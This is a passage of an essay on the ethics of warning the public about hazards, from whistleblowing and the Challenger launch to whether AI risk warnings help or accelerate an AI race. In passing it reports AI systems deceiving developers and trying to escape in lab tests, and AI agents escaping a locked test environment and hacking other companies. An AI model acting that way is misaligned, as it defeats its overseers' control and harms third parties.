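Steuwer concludes that the weakness of the ex post view strengthens the case for the ex ante view. But it does so only slightly, because it is still just as hard to believe that we should save Ted.

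### Francis's alternative

Francis suggests that the "strength" of a claim has been used to settle three questions: whether the claim counts at all when it competes with others, how much it counts, and whether it can stop weaker claims from counting. In his view, the worst that might happen to the person should determine whether their claim counts at all. Their expected loss, which takes account of probability, should determine how much the claim counts and whether it can exclude others.

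The New Yorkers' claims count against the Texans' because each New Yorker might die. After discounting, the New Yorkers' claims add up to 800 lives against the Texans' 100, so we should protect the New Yorkers. But Bill's tiny risk can't exclude other people's broken fingers from consideration, because his expected loss is too small.

The table shows which harm we should prevent under each view. The ex ante and ex post columns use partial aggregation, and the last two rows are for a very large number of migraines.

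| Choice | Full aggregation | Ex ante | Ex post | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted's death, or 800 random deaths among 8 million people | 800 deaths | Ted's death | 800 deaths | 800 deaths |
| 100 certain deaths, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of 8 million | The risk to 8 million | 100 deaths | 100 deaths | The risk to 8 million |
| One random death in a large population, or migraines | Migraines | Migraines | The death | Migraines |
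| A known person's death, or migraines | Migraines | The death | The death | The death |

The third row is the hardest for Francis to defend. He roughly estimates that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems might kill between 100 and 330 people a year. It is far from obvious that airlines must do without the systems. If making them instead killed several known people with a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. But Rulli and Millum could answer that we tolerate the pollution only because its victims are not salient.

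The ex ante view and Francis's alternative also share a difficulty, because whose claims count can depend on how we describe the people at risk. Suppose that a virus has infected a whole city, and we know everyone in it by legal name. It will kill Superman and seriously harm everyone else, though not quite seriously enough for their claims to count against a claim to be saved from certain death. We know only that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. If we identify people by legal name, two men each have a 50 per cent chance of dying, and everyone else's claims count. But those claims don't count if we identify the victim as "Superman", because one man is then certain to die.

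Francis answers that each person's claim should match that person's own assessment of the risk, but he applies this only when the rescuer and the people at risk have the same information. He leaves other cases open, which is awkward for a theory of warnings because a warner knows something that the people in danger don't.

### What this means for a warning

In most of these cases, both options save lives. Deciding whether to warn people often means weighing lives against money or embarrassment. Even if unknown victims have weaker claims, those claims may then be strong enough to require a warning.

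Suppose an AI system has 8 million users and a flaw that will kill 800 of them, but nobody knows which 800. A warning would save 400 of them, so each user's risk of death would fall by 400 / 8 million, or 1 in 20,000. We assumed earlier that a shareholder would accept a 1 in 200,000 risk of death to avoid losing $50. At that rate, the warning is worth $500 to each user. If the warning would cost each of the company's 20,000 shareholders $50, every user has a stronger claim than any shareholder. Even someone who judges claims ex ante and rejects all aggregation should favour the warning.

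If the flaw would kill only 40 users and a warning would save 20 of them, the warning would be worth $25 to each user. Someone who rejects all aggregation would then side with the shareholders, whose claims are worth $50 each. But under partial aggregation, claims this close in size can be added up, and the users' total of $200 million far outweighs the shareholders' $1 million.

The ex ante view is harder to accept when one person would bear the whole burden. The engineer who would lose $1 million by reporting the first flaw has far more at stake ex ante than any user. If that makes the users' claims irrelevant, then even an outsider who could either protect the engineer's career or save 400 users ought to protect her career. That is about as hard to believe as the verdict on Ted. On Francis's view, the users' claims count because each of them might die. The engineer may still have a personal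 permission to keep quiet, but it has to be strong enough to excuse 400 deaths.

Some warnings would protect some people's lives but endanger others', such as one that would halt production of a medicine that patients need. Curran and Francis could then disagree about what a company should do. But Curran notes that her argument depends on how little Arthur's money reduces the risk, not on how small the risk was to begin with. A warning about a particular flaw might reduce each person's risk of death by much more. If a flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone in a city, and a warning would halve that chance, each resident's risk falls by 1 in 200. Harry might not have to cross a road that killed one in every 200 pedestrians. By the test Curran uses, the residents' claims might therefore be relevant even when someone else faces certain death.

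### Would you speak if they had names?

Someone inclined to keep quiet about a hazard can ask whether they would speak if they knew who the victims would be. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 1 in 10 chance that faulty batteries will kill three of her company's 100,000 customers. She can imagine having a list of three customers and a 1 in 10 chance that the batteries will kill the people on it. If she would feel bound to warn those three people, then neither the low probability nor the burden of speaking explains her silence, because both are the same whether or not she has the list.

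She has to keep the 1 in 10 chance in mind, or the exercise will make every suspected hazard feel certain. She should also imagine that she can reach the three only through the same public notice, since a notice will miss people whom a phone call would reach.

A defender of the ex ante view could object that knowing the names changes the strength of each person's claim. With the envelope, three people each have a 1 in 10 chance of dying, while without it, 100,000 people each have a chance of about 1 in 330,000 and so a much weaker claim. But that difference matters only if a stronger claim competes with theirs. At our exchange rate, removing a risk of that size is worth about $30 to each customer, and sparing the engineer an awkward meeting with her manager is hardly a reason to deny that to 100,000 people. If warning them would end her career, the envelope example is less conclusive, because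 her answer may depend on whether she thinks we should save Ted.

The question also shows only that the engineer is inconsistent, and leaves open how she should correct it. When Small and colleagues pointed out the same inconsistency to donors, they gave less to Rokia. The engineer could likewise decide that even three named people are not worth an awkward meeting, but she would find that hard to justify to them.

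## Whether a warning must be able to help

An engineer who believes that nobody would listen to her won't be persuaded to warn by imagining the victims' names. If she is right, *e* is zero and her warning would save no one, so a duty of rescue gives her no reason to issue it. But people who know of a hazard can seldom tell in advance whether anyone will listen, so they have to decide how likely a warning must be to help before they owe one.

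### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known answer, in writing about engineers at large companies. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his five conditions. An engineer may tell the public about a dangerous product if the first three hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has told her superiors about her concerns.
3. Her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

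She has a *duty* to tell the public only if two more hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

The fifth condition is very hard to meet, because an engineer almost never has strong evidence about what journalists, regulators and customers will do. Read literally, it excuses her from giving a warning with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 people, an expected 100 lives. But if the other conditions held, she would have to give a warning that was certain to save two people.

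Some teachers use a milder version. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* requires only that the whistleblower have good reason to think that going public will probably avert the harm without excessive burden. A 1 in 10 chance would still be too low. This version also combines two separate questions, whether the warning would work and how great a burden it would impose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* argues that whistleblowers often suffer badly, and that nobody has to make a huge sacrifice for an attempt that will probably fail. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator. The company's lawyers then hounded him and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone facing that could reasonably want a good chance of success before speaking up. But a poor chance of success doesn't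 excuse an engineer who could send an anonymous email in five minutes from doing so.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a proposed legal standard that fits this better. It would protect people who reasonably believe that disclosing a danger from AI would *reduce the probability* of a catastrophic incident. The proposal is about protecting people who warn, but the same test seems right for deciding who has a duty to warn, provided that we consider the burden on the warner separately.

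### The night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who argued that it was too cold to launch *Challenger*. When his managers overruled them, he stopped arguing. He thought going further would be disloyal, and later told investigators that "there was no point in me doing anything any further" (quoted in Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study*).

The shuttle lifted off about twelve hours after that decision. One of the engineers, Bob Ebeling, told his wife it was going to blow up. Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Quiz* (2016) argues that the engineers should have used those hours to call a reporter or go on television.

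Suppose Boisjoly thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that the cold would destroy the shuttle, and a 1 in 20 chance that a call to a newsroom would stop the launch. With seven people aboard, the call would save 0.2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.07 lives in expectation. We valued the loss of an engineer's career and shares at 0.1 lives, so if Boisjoly stood to lose as much, even a consequentialist would narrowly excuse him for not calling. If he was as sure as Ebeling that the shuttle would be destroyed, the call would save 0.35 lives in expectation, and by the same reasoning he should have made it.

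De George's conditions would have excused all the engineers, even Ebeling. None of them had strong evidence that a call would work, and they had limited data on how the seals behaved in the cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that the company had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. A duty that begins only when the evidence would convince an impartial observer may repeat the mistake of requiring proof of danger, since uncertainty about the seals was a reason to delay the launch.

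The engineers could also have tried to warn the astronauts, who knew nothing about the problem with the seals and could have refused to fly. A message would have been hard to deliver overnight, but if it had even a 1 in 2 chance of stopping the launch, it would have saved 0.7 lives in expectation at the lower estimate of the danger. Boisjoly had done more than almost anyone else, but nobody had told the astronauts. He told the Associated Press in 1988 that he had long felt guilty for not doing more, but had come to believe that he "did everything I could" (quoted in Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013)).

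### Davis's objections

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1996 that the standard theory of whistleblowing, which is essentially De George's, conflicts with what we know about whistleblowers. He too used Boisjoly as a test, but focused on what happened after the disaster. Despite strong pressure from Thiokol's top officials, Boisjoly told a presidential commission how the company had come to approve the launch. Weil, in *Whistleblowing*, suggests that Boisjoly's earlier arguments don't count as whistleblowing because he made them through approved channels.

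Davis described three paradoxes. The *paradox of burden* is that the standard theory bases the duty on preventing harm at little burden to oneself, but whistleblowers typically suffer heavily. Thiokol treated Boisjoly as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave. The *paradox of missing harm* is that whistleblowers often reveal wrongdoing that no longer threatens anyone. When Boisjoly testified, the crew were already dead. A false account of the launch would have wronged the public, but Davis thought that calling this a "harm" would make the word almost meaningless. The *paradox of failure* is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they reveal, so they seldom have good reason to expect that they will. On the standard theory, Boisjoly therefore had no duty to testify, and it is unclear why he was even justified in doing so.

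The missing harm is the easiest to find, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again and later crews would be at risk if the investigators misunderstood what had gone wrong. Boisjoly said that his memos changed the investigation by forcing the commission to examine the management as well as the technical causes. The commission might have done so without him, but he had some reason to think that his testimony would protect people.

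The other two paradoxes are harder to dismiss. A defender of De George can say that heavy burdens and poor prospects show only that whistleblowing is usually admirable rather than required. This position is consistent and seems right for many employees. But it gives the public very little protection, because it would rarely require anyone to speak.

The evidence that whistleblowers usually fail is also thin. *Don't Blow the Whistle!* argues that open disclosure to the authorities is usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and the aim of putting things right, and recommends leaking anonymously instead. Yet one of its cases is a partial success. Richard Boyle revealed that the Australian Tax Office was using oppressive methods to recover debts from small businesses. The office stopped using them, and then dismissed and prosecuted him. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case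 Studies* (2026) notes that researchers have published only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing, so nobody can say with confidence how often it works.

Davis's alternative is based on avoiding complicity, so it doesn't require a warning to succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an employee must speak out if she believes that her firm is engaged in serious wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. On this view, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have helped Thiokol mislead the commission.

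Davis's account seems right about some employees of AI companies. Suppose a company keeps citing an engineer's old test results to show that its system is safe, and she has since found that the tests missed a serious flaw. She should correct the record even if she expects everyone to ignore her. But the account covers only current insiders. Critics find this odd because it implies that Edward Snowden was not a whistleblower. The account also gives no duty to an outside researcher who discovers the flaw but has contributed nothing to the company's work. The researcher's duty has to come from the people she might protect, so her chances of protecting them still matter.

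### Hopeless warnings and unsuccessful ones

A warning that cannot help is different from one that will probably fail. Suppose a scientist sees a wave that will hit an island of 2,000 people in ten seconds, and the island has no sirens. She has nobody to call, so she has no duty to warn. Now suppose the wave is half an hour away, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone will answer the harbour telephone and get everyone to high ground. Her call will probably achieve nothing, but it would save 100 lives in expectation, so not making it would be outrageous.

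People easily go from thinking that a warning probably won't work to thinking that there is no point in giving it. They may be discouraged, and the second belief is also more comfortable because it implies that they have no duty to warn.

A warning that fails may still have been right to give. The Thiokol engineers' arguments did not stop the Challenger launch, but nobody thinks they should have kept quiet. We should judge a warning by what the warner had reason to believe at the time. By that standard, some successful warnings were wrong to give. An employee who has no evidence but publishes a rumour that a medicine is poisonous has acted badly, even if the rumour turns out to be true. People also should not give a warning that they can foresee will do more harm than good, even if many people would listen to it.

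Past failures affect what a warner should expect next. An engineer whose manager has ignored nine reports has little reason to send him a tenth. But she has learned only how the manager responds, and a regulator or the board may respond differently.

### What can an ordinary person do?

The same doubt arises about warning the public that AI may be catastrophic. Someone who learns that her home battery may catch fire can unplug it, but a bus driver who learns that companies may lose control of AI can't shut it down or go somewhere safe. One might conclude that telling her would only frighten her.

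However, a warning can prevent harm in three ways besides helping people protect themselves. People who hear it can press those in charge of the hazard to make it safer. Regulators, courts, investors and other institutions can use it as grounds to act. People can also prepare, so that the harm is smaller if it comes.

| How the warning works | Faulty home battery | Pandemic started with AI's help | Loss of control over AI |
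|---|---|---|---|
| People protect themselves | Unplug it | Stay at home and wear masks | Almost nothing |
| People press those in charge | Demand a refund or recall | Demand safeguards against misuse | Demand slower or safer development |
| Institutions act | A regulator orders a recall | A law requires outside testing | A law or treaty limits development |
| People prepare | Fit a smoke alarm | Stockpile vaccines and equipment | Plan for shutdowns and outages |

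When people cannot protect themselves, a warning can still help in the second and third ways. It can help in the fourth way only if the disaster leaves survivors, because nobody can prepare to limit the damage from extinction.

The bus driver could vote for a candidate who wants stricter rules, write to her representative, join a campaign or give money. According to an online *Summary* of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, $10,000 spent on AI safety might reduce the chance that AI causes extinction this century by 1 in 10 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 0.8 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if the money went to a malaria charity. But Kosonen cautiously assumed that the risk was only 0.1 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, which the summary gives as the median expert estimate, and the donation reduces it by the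 same proportion, it would save 40 lives in expectation.

If a warning reached a million people and 1 in 1,000 of them gave $100, it would save about 8 lives on the cautious figure and 400 on the higher one. The other 999,000 people would do nothing, but a warner should count their worry as part of *k*.

Warnings that tell people what to do seem to work better. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, most of whom had seen frightening messages about health or safety. On average, these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none, a fairly small effect. The effect was about twice as large when the message also assured people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would work. Messages without this assurance still had some effect, and Tannenbaum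 and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

This counts against the idea that a warning without a remedy only paralyses its audience. But the studies mostly concerned things people could do for themselves, such as using sunscreen or getting a vaccination. A doctor can promise a patient that these steps help, but a warner can't honestly promise the bus driver that writing to her legislator will, because nobody can know that in advance. The warner can at least tell her which bill is before the legislature and whom to contact.

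### Telling investors about injured miners

There is good evidence that a warning can work through institutions, even when its information is not new. In 2010 the United States began requiring mining companies registered with its securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find those records on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. The requirement reduced injuries by about 13 per cent and safety citations by about 11 per cent, though the mines also became slightly less productive.

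In our terms, moving the records into financial reports had an efficacy of about 0.13. Christensen and colleagues think this was probably because investors became more aware of the mines' safety problems. The comparison isn't perfect, since an explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia that April may have brought more scrutiny to large listed companies than to small private ones. But it suggests that *e* depends on who receives a warning as well as what it contains.

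Financial reports do not yet do the same for AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm to the financial filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the types of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and harm to other people counts only if it threatens the company's finances. An engineer therefore can't assume that investors will learn of a danger to the public unless somebody tells them.

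Publicity has sometimes changed AI systems directly. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three companies' software for identifying the gender of faces. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, and Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, but without an earlier comparable test we can't tell whether it was improving too. The fault was also much easier to measure and correct than a tendency to escape human control would be.

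### Have warnings about AI moved governments?

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later, Britain announced a summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

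Von der Leyen's speech shows that the statement reached people in power and gave them words to use, but they might have done as much without it. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and alarmed many people who never read the statement. Britain's prime minister had met the heads of the same three companies a week before it was published. Some of the policies also didn't last. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

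The influence of the open letter in which Kokotajlo and others asked for a right to warn is easier to trace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the letter when discussing whistleblower protections, and a few months later the state enacted SB 53, which contains such protections. The citation shows that people advising the state knew about the letter, though legislators might have included the protections without it.

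*Will there be warning shots?*, a companion essay to a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, says that warnings had achieved very little by August 2025. AI systems had already deceived their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the essay describes humanity's response as "more or less, a collective shrug". It argues that a warning helps only if people are ready to act on it. It gives the example of COVID-19, which did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though many experts thought the pandemic might have begun with a laboratory leak.

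The response was much stronger in the summer of 2026. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself said that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress and that it hoped to help develop the tools (statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

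In September the heads of three rival companies publicly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down together. On September 29, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

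These events may not have caused one another. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said that the world might have to pace AI development. The incident could explain why Altman changed his tone, why more people signed the letter and why the White House wanted an agreement, even if the letter persuaded nobody.

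The accord's content gives another reason for doubt. The letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development internationally, and Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. Safety teams and auditors may be useful, but neither had asked for them. If the warnings influenced the accord, they probably made it harder for the government to do nothing, while other pressures shaped what it did.

Christensen and colleagues could estimate the effect of disclosure because some mines were subject to the new rule and others were not. We have no such comparison for "Pacing the Frontier", because we cannot observe what the United States would have done if nobody had signed it. Historians may eventually learn from officials' records whether the letter came up during the drafting of the accord. Until then, we can say only that governments have sometimes acted soon after prominent warnings, which is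 weak evidence that *e* is above zero. The same pattern is much better evidence that warnings alone had not stopped the companies from building more capable systems. Anthropic did later delay training its next model, but its own chief executive had been giving the warnings.

Weak evidence may be enough for someone deciding whether to speak. Signing a letter can take only a minute, so the signer needs only a small chance that it will help, whereas a legislator needs to know which policies work before spending billions on them.

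### One warning among many

After 1,323 people have signed a letter, the next person may think her signature will make no difference. Santa Clara University gives a list of conditions for a duty to help, taken from a 1972 study of corporate responsibility. One condition is that no other help is available, and she might say that plenty of others are already helping.

That would be a good excuse if the others were sure to succeed. A swimmer need not jump in when a lifeguard has already reached the child. But none of the signatories knows whether the letter will work, and a person can use the fact that others have given a warning as an excuse to do nothing. *Will there be warning shots?* describes how someone might think, "now that people have been warned, maybe things are going to be fine".

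Kosonen uses an asteroid example to show what is wrong with the idea that one person's contribution is too small to matter. An asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and we have many defences, each with a small cost and a very low chance of working. Say there are 10,000 missiles, each with its own commander and a 1 in 1,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. If every commander ignores chances that small, nobody fires and everyone dies. If they all fire, the chance that every missile misses is only about 1 in 22,000. Kosonen therefore suggests that each commander should consider the chance that the group will succeed.

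A commenter on the summary objects that this makes little sense for a consequentialist. A commander controls one missile, and the outcomes of her choice depend only on what that missile adds, so the commenter sees no reason for her to care about a probability she can't affect. Kosonen discusses some possible answers, such as the view that people should follow whatever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it. The commenter replies that nobody gets to choose which rule everyone else will follow. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

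The objection seems right, but it matters only to consequentialists who ignore small chances. One who counts small chances can consider her own missile and still fire. Even the last commander, who knows that the other 9,999 have fired, has about a 1 in 22 million chance of making the difference. With 8 billion people at risk, her firing saves about 360 lives in expectation.

The same reasoning applies to a letter. Suppose a government will adopt a policy once enough people sign, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2,000. Each signature then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive. If the policy would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and each signature would save 40 in expectation. This is as true of the 1,324th signature as of the first, unless the signatories learn that the government has already decided.

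Judging the group's effort as a whole gives people who ignore small chances less reason to act than Kosonen hopes. She cautiously estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That is below Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, so someone who accepts the cut-off could dismiss the whole effort as well as their own part in it. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, the same spending would reduce it by 1 in 2,000, which is above the cut-off.

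Real warnings also differ from missiles in that they are not independent of one another. A minister who distrusts AI companies may discount all 1,324 signatures for the same reason, and another researcher's name would not change that. Someone who has new evidence, or can reach a person who has not yet listened, may add much more. For example, if the danger is a pathogen designed with AI's help, a doctor running an emergency department could tell the health minister how quickly the hospital's wards would fill.

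## Whether public warnings about AI speed up the race to build it

On hearing that terrorists could design a pathogen with AI's help, a health minister may get hospitals ready, while a defence minister may decide that the country needs better AI than its rivals have. If enough people react like the defence minister, the warning makes the danger worse, so *e* is negative and a duty of rescue gives nobody a reason to speak. This worry is serious because people who feared AI founded some of the companies that now lead the race to build it.

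### How a warning could add to the danger

Anyone who says that AI might kill everyone also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful. "Doomsaying is great marketing," the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023. Businesses may buy AI for fear that competitors will overtake them, and money and talented people may follow into the field. Some people may accept that the technology is dangerous and conclude that they should build it before someone less careful does. Governments may focus mainly on the risk that another country could get it first.

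Each of these reactions adds to the danger only under certain conditions.

| How people react | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| They notice how powerful AI could be, and want it | They did not already know, and the power impresses them more than the danger |
| They invest in AI or go to work on it | Their money or work makes systems more capable, and would otherwise have gone elsewhere |
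| They build it first so that others do not | Their project makes the others hurry instead of taking their place |
| They fear that a rival country will get ahead | They think that whoever builds it will control it, and they are able to speed up the work |

The clearest example of warnings leading someone to seek a dangerous technology comes from terrorism. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that they had noticed biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Al-Qaeda then tried to produce anthrax in Afghanistan, and failed. The heads of AI companies in 2026 are in a different position, because they already know that AI is powerful.

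Someone who fully believes a warning about losing control of AI has no reason to race to build it, because a system that nobody can control is of no use to the winner. Such a warning speeds up development only if people believe that AI will be powerful but doubt that they will lose control of it. A warning about a weapon that its owner can control is more likely to start a race, since people may fully believe it and still want to be first.

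### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard. He warned that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, suggested that Germany was already interested, and urged the American government to support research. Einstein was not asking for restraint, so if his letter led to the bomb, it did roughly what he intended. It is still a good test of whether a government that fears a rival will start building the technology it has been warned about.

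Einstein's 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs led to little work on one at first. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official American history, describes how Roosevelt's friend Alexander Sachs presented the letter that October and won him over at breakfast the next day. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee, and in February 1940 the government spent its first $6,000. Enrico Fermi, who was working with Szilard on chain reactions, had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb was certainly not possible before 1945.

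Work sped up that July, when a draft report arrived from Britain's MAUD Committee. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt in October. By November an American committee had confirmed the main conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt approved the next steps in January 1942.

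Wellerstein (2014) doubts, in *A bomb without Einstein?*, that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Others had already told Roosevelt about fission, and by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. But the Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because it led Roosevelt to set up the committee. Wellerstein's view seems closer to the truth, since a committee that discouraged the project is unlikely to have caused it. The committee did, however, recommend paying for Fermi and Szilard's experiments, which became important once physicists realised that a reactor could make plutonium.

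The MAUD report also reminded the Americans that scientists in Germany had discovered fission almost three years earlier. But Einstein had raised the same fear in 1939 with little effect. The report added an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need, a method for producing it and a date by which a bomb could be ready. Technical details that make a dangerous project look feasible may therefore do more to start a race than general alarm.

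The fear of a German bomb proved mistaken. German scientists made little progress toward one during the war, and in 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known they would fail. He could not have known that in 1939, and his fear was reasonable, but someone who warns a government about a rival should remember that the rival may not be racing.

Keeping quiet would not have been safe either. Szilard pressed other physicists to stop publishing their work on fission, and from 1940 the Americans did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from Western journals, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British work, so Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive. If the Germans had concealed the discovery of fission in 1938, that would also have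 gained little. The physicist Ernest Lawrence, whom Wellerstein quotes, thought Americans would have made the same discovery within a few weeks.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that such systems could kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI (quoted in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*).

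Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Yudkowsky helped introduce them to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel, but that introduction was not a warning about AI. Thiel's firm also seems to have invested for ordinary reasons. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, in a podcast summarised by Shortform (2026), describes the investment as a contrarian bet. One partner championed DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to back improbable companies. Fear did play some part, since Legg said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but he had chosen to work on it anyway.

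Without Yudkowsky, DeepMind's founders might not have found funding in 2010. That would have mattered less after 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet showed how much neural networks could do and large companies began hiring people who built them. His help may have given DeepMind a head start of a few years, but it probably did not determine whether anyone would build such systems.

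Warnings had a more direct influence on OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May, in an email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, he wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Fortune (2023) reports that the founders made OpenAI a non-profit in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, because they feared that Google's lead could become a monopoly.

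Altman may have wanted to build AGI even without the warnings. He later told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was" at the time (quoted in Fortune (2025)). But Musk, who supplied much of the early money, had been comparing AI to summoning a demon, and he probably would not have funded OpenAI if nobody had frightened him about AI.

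If OpenAI had never existed, Google would probably have stayed ahead and moved more slowly. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a chatbot it had not widely released. The warnings that led to OpenAI therefore probably made the public race start earlier. A year or two earlier seems more plausible than a decade, because several companies already had most of what they needed.

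Yudkowsky himself thought that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found another AI company, Anthropic. These companies are the best evidence that warnings about AI can backfire. The warnings backfired by reaching a few people with the money and skill to build AI, who decided they would build it more safely than whoever was ahead.

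Many AI researchers at the time expected warnings to slow AI development. A speaker on the podcast episode *The Scouts* describes a 2015 meeting attended by Hassabis, Yudkowsky, Musk, Bostrom and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. He recalls that people in the field felt threatened by talk of danger and worried that it would hurt funding. Soon after the meeting, Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, so his fear of AI led him to pay for safety research and then for a new competitor.

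### Telling governments that they are in a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of an actual race. These risks include encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and making conflict more likely. They recommended looking for descriptions that would encourage countries to cooperate.

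Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of an AI race with China spread in the United States after China published a national AI plan in 2017. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025 the head of Scale AI, a company with military contracts, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell President Trump that America had to win "the AI war".

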